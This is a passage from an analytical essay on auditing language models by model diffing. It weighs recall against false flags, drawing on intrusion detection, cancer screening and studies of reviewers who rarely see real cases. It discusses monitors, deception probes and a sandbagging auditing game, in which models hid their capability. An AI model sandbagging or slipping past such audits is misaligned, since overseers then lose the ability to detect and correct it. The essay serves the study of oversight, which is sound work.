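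Ranking the features well would help in the same way. Assuming a random order is pessimistic because an auditor can start with the features that look most dangerous or that appeared in several training runs.

If B's list includes everything on A's, its 700 additional flags contain 40 additional real differences, or one in 17.5. Switching from A to B is therefore worthwhile only if finding a real difference is worth more than 17.5 checks. The threshold for B's list as a whole is only ten checks, because that average includes the flags from A's list, which are more often real.

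### Why rare differences make most alarms false

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before model diffing. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Nearly everyone is healthy, so the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick.

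The same calculation applies to an intrusion detector, a program that raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack in a computer's logs. If b is the share of log records that belong to attacks, D the detection rate (recall) and F the textbook false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

b · D / (b · D + (1 − b) · F).

Axelsson assumes a small office that produces a million records a day and suffers two attacks, each affecting ten records. The base rate b is therefore one in 50,000. Even with perfect detection, the false alarm rate F must be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, while keeping perfect detection and raising F to one in 1,000 reduces it to 2%. The false alarm rate therefore affects the value of an alarm far more than recall does.

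A model diff has a similar imbalance, though perhaps a milder one. Five confirmed features among 13,106 reserved entries is about one in 2,600, and the true share could be higher because steering did not settle every case. The larger difference is that a diff produces one list, which an auditor can work through over several weeks, while Axelsson's office gets a million new records every day. That advantage shrinks if developers run a diff on each model update, as Anthropic proposes. Weekly updates with 602 flags each would produce more than 31,000 flags a year.

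Axelsson also compared two kinds of detector. Signature detectors look for known attacks, and the best of them came close to the required false alarm rate, but they missed many more attacks of new kinds. Anomaly detectors flag anything unusual, so they can in principle catch new attacks, but some had false alarm rates orders of magnitude too high. Safety evaluations resemble signature detectors, and model diffing resembles anomaly detectors. In both fields, looking for unknown problems probably produces a longer list of harmless oddities.

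### High recall without information

A tool can reach any level of recall by flagging enough items, and flagging everything gives 100%. Recall is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how often the tool flags items that are fine.

*Recall Without Discrimination* (Rajan, 2026) describes a system that had high recall but flagged repaired code about as often as vulnerable code. Four AI agents review a piece of code for security flaws, and the system flags the code if any of them objects. An earlier version of the paper reported a recall of 82.7%. Rajan retested the system on 100 vulnerable functions and 102 repaired ones, which formed 100 pairs of the same function before and after a fix. The system flagged about 83% of the vulnerable functions and 85% of the repaired ones.

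The system's overall accuracy was 48.5%, slightly worse than a coin toss. It classified both versions in a pair correctly only 2% of the time. Independent random verdicts with the same flagging rates would have been correct for both about 12% of the time, so the system must usually have given both versions the same verdict. Flagging every function would have produced a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall (0.66 against 0.61, calculated from the reported rates).

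The original evaluation seemed to show that combining four agents helped, but its data contained only vulnerable functions, so every extra flag counted as a success. On the paired data, combining the agents raised recall and false positives at the same rate. Pooling the lists from several DFC training runs also takes a union of flags, so an auditor who does this needs some count of the false flags too.

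Labelling more features as exclusive would not by itself have raised the DFC's recall in the synthetic test. But it could have raised the number of political features found for Llama and Qwen, so we can't infer much about precision from that number without a control, such as comparing a model with itself.

Some of Rajan's other results are more encouraging for model diffing. When three recent Claude models saw both versions of a function together, they picked the vulnerable one 89–96% of the time. Always choosing the shorter version would have been right 82% of the time, so their advantage is smaller than it looks, and four older models did not beat that baseline. By contrast, when the models judged functions one at a time, only two of the seven were clearly better than chance, and those two often cited the published record of the flaw in their answers.

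Higher recall doesn't always reduce precision. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) tested AI auditors on trading strategies whose trials on past market data were flawed, and on clean versions as controls. With an open-ended prompt, the main auditor missed 13 of 48 flawed programs and raised 45 unsupported flags. With prompts that specified what to look for, recall rose to 100%. With one of these prompts, a DeepSeek model falsely flagged 20.8% of clean programs. Another, written with clean submissions in mind, reduced that to zero without lowering recall.

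That improvement relied on a list of known flaws. Without the list, the auditor found flaws with familiar names but missed those hidden in the data preparation. An auditor looking for unknown behaviours has no such list, so the trade-off between recall and false positives is harder to avoid.

### What a second test adds

Medical screening programs have used the screen-and-verify approach for decades. A two-stage process can be precise even if its first stage is not, provided the stages make different errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 features are real. The first test flags 95 of them and 10% of the rest, for 1,085 flags at a precision of 9%. A second test that keeps 90% of the real features and 5% of the false ones leaves about 85 real and 50 false, a precision of 63%. If the second test shared the first test's sources of error and kept half of the false flags, precision would be only 15%.

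Jacobs, Menon and colleagues (2016), in *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial*, compared a two-stage method with a single test in a trial of more than 200,000 women. One group had an annual blood test, followed by ultrasound if the result suggested a high risk. Another group had ultrasound as the first test. Adding a different kind of evidence improved both recall and precision. The two-stage method detected 84% of the ovarian cancers diagnosed within a year of screening, compared with 73% for ultrasound, and led to about two unnecessary operations for each cancer found, compared with ten for ultrasound.

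The tests in Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure are less independent because they rely on the same Claude model at every stage. But steering adds new evidence because it changes the model's output.

The burden of the second test matters as much as its accuracy. Confirming ovarian cancer requires major surgery, since a biopsy could spread the disease. For that reason, *Recommendations and Choices for BRCA Mutation Carriers at Risk for Ovarian Cancer* gives a suggested minimum of one real cancer in every ten positive results. Under the checking rule, this means that finding one cancer has to be worth at least ten operations. In an earlier American trial reviewed in *Ovarian cancer screening*, 15% of the women who had surgery for a false positive suffered a serious complication.

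Lung cancer screening tolerates far more false positives. *Circulating Biomarkers for Early Stage Non-Small Cell Lung Carcinoma Detection* reports that 96% of the positive scans in a large American trial were false, yet deaths from lung cancer were 20% lower than among people screened by chest X-ray. Most false positives did little physical harm. *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program?* reports that fewer than 0.1% of the positive scans in people without cancer led to a major complication from an invasive procedure. It gives the trial's false-positive rate as about 28% rather than 96% because it divides by a different total. The DFC results have the same ambiguity.

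| Screening method | False positives per cancer found | Effect on deaths from the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Lung scan | About 24 positive scans | 20% lower than with chest X-rays |
| Blood test, then ultrasound (ovarian) | About 2 operations | No significant reduction |
| Ultrasound alone (ovarian) | About 10 operations | No significant reduction |

The ovarian results in the last column come from the trial's long-term follow-up, *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021). The two-stage method increased the number of cancers caught at the earliest stage by 47%, but 0.6% of the women in every group, screened or not, died of the disease. Finding cancers earlier did not save lives, so L was close to zero and even a precise list was not worth producing.

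An audit can likewise find a feature without averting a loss, because the finding helps only if somebody can then do something they would not have done otherwise. Jiralerspong and Bricken already expected the behaviour that matches the CCP alignment feature because of earlier research, and refusing copyrighted text is hardly a severe danger. The confirmed features are evidence that the method can find real differences, but the high value of L in the recall-first argument applies to a dangerous behaviour, which no cross-architecture diff has yet found.

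The lung trial also suggests tightening a screen after a more inclusive one has produced results. The trial followed up any growth of at least 4 millimetres. *Lung cancer in the emergency department* reports that American radiologists later raised the minimum to 6 millimetres and adopted other criteria, changes that would have cut the trial's false positives by 50–75%. They could choose those criteria sensibly because the more inclusive trial had come first. Auditors might likewise start with a long list of flags, record which kinds turn out to be real, and raise the threshold later.

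### Reviewers who rarely see a real case

The capacity example assumed that a reviewer recognises a real feature equally well on a good list and a poor one, but people often recognise targets less reliably when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which kept the share of cancers at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 scans in one sitting, with cancer in half the scans, they missed 12%.

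Besides having a different share of cancers, the second setting was obviously an experiment. But Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. They attribute the misses mainly to a shift in judgement, in which people who expect few real cases become less willing to call a doubtful one real. This can happen without tiredness, though tiredness would make it worse.

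Applying these miss rates to an audit gives a rough idea of their effect. If reviewers missed 12% of the real differences on method A's list and 30% on method B's, they would find 35 with A and 56 with B's 800 checks. B would still yield more, but it would need about 500 checks to match A instead of 400.

Splitting the task into two steps may not help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people first picked the item most like the target and then decided whether it was a target. Picking the closest match had eliminated the extra misses that occur when targets are rare in a previous experiment, but they returned at the second decision. Screen-and-verify uses the same two steps, so a person who verifies hundreds of flags and rejects nearly all of them may start rejecting real ones.

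Becker and colleagues had more success with probes, which are known targets mixed into the work. In their first experiment, students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays that contained a T and gave feedback after each one, the students found more of the other Ts, and their false alarms hardly changed. An auditor could similarly add features with known effects to the list a reviewer checks, which would also measure how many real features the reviewer misses.

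When the students searched for two kinds of target, the benefit of probes for each kind depended on how often the probes matched it. Probes about censorship might therefore help reviewers notice only censorship, which is a limitation when the behaviours are unknown. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

Unlike some other studies, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, possibly because its task was easy. Rarity may also affect language models less, since a judge that receives each feature in a separate query has no information about how rare the real ones have been.

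### What the auditor does with a flag

Recall deserves priority early in an audit if a flag leads only to another test and missing the behaviour risks severe harm that someone could still prevent. The second test should need few resources and use different evidence from the first. Jiralerspong and Bricken met most of these conditions when they followed up their flags with steering experiments on openly available models, where a false flag used some computing time.

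**Public accusations** need much higher precision. The CCP alignment feature shows how a public claim can go beyond the evidence. Anthropic's article calls the feature "absent in the American models we compared them against", but the paper claims only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to it, not that Llama lacks the concept. Anthropic also says the method can't determine whether such a behaviour was deliberate or came from the training data. An auditor who accused a developer of planting propaganda would therefore need separate evidence of intent.

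Blocking a release based on a raw diff would make little sense. The DFC nearly always fills thousands of exclusive entries, so a rule that blocked any model with a flagged feature would block almost every model, much as Rajan's system flagged almost every function. A brief delay to run more tests is less disruptive than a ban, which justifies a lower threshold. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit code and data, notes that recall depends on how severe a finding must be before it leads to a block, and that researchers rarely report this threshold. A developer who quotes an audit's recall should therefore say which decision it refers to.

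When a developer edits a model, each false flag leads to a change in something that may have been working. If the developer suppressed all 602 safety-flagged features to remove five confirmed behaviours, the other 597 changes would have no known benefit. Acting on a correct flag can also do damage, as when suppressing the copyright refusal feature made GPT-OSS much less coherent.

**Continuous monitoring** raises Axelsson's problem again. Suppose a developer monitors ten million conversations a day, ten of which are dangerous, with a detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff would receive about 10,000 alarms a day, and only about one in 1,000 would be real. Studies of power stations, mills and ships suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before false alarms become that common. Axelsson thinks even 50% false alarms would be too many, though nobody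 had tested this with security staff when he wrote. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* says that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the system useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times instead.

### The case for putting precision first

Even if a miss is worse than a false flag, there can be reasons to prefer a shorter list. False flags cause misses when they use up the available checks, and misleading tools lowered the auditor's success rate in AuditBench. False flags also make people distrust correct ones. In the sandbagging game, the auditors discounted a deception probe that had correctly singled out one of the two sandbagging models. A longer list also may not improve recall. In Minder and colleagues' comparison, the crosscoder with the L1 penalty flagged far more chat-only features than the one with BatchTopK, but most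 of the L1 crosscoder's flags failed the latent scaling test.

The argument can also justify checking any list, because if a missed feature could be catastrophic, the auditor can make L as large as they like. It is also hard to show from results that a list isn't worth checking. Suppose one find justifies 500 checks, so checking is worthwhile only if at least one flag in 500 is real. An auditor would need about 1,500 consecutive checks without a find to be 95% confident that the yield was below that level, and the safety-flagged list is less than half that long.

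An auditor can improve precision later by filtering the flagged features, but no filter can recover a feature that the crosscoder never learned. The auditor also doesn't have to read the whole list, and can instead rank the flags, check as many as the budget allows and publish only those that pass strict tests. In the synthetic test, the DFC learned exclusive concepts that the other designs missed.

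This resolves the problem of wasted checks only if the filters or the ranking work. In the capacity example, an auditor with 200 checks and no filter should choose the precise method, however serious a miss would be, because the precise method finds twice as many real differences. The seriousness of a miss is a reason to run more checks, but it does not help random checks find more real differences.

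The reply doesn't resolve the problem of an unlimited L. An auditor could limit L by deciding before the diff what a find is worth, how many flags to check and what result would count as confirmation. Otherwise, after hundreds of failed checks, the auditor would be tempted to raise the supposed value of a find to justify continuing.
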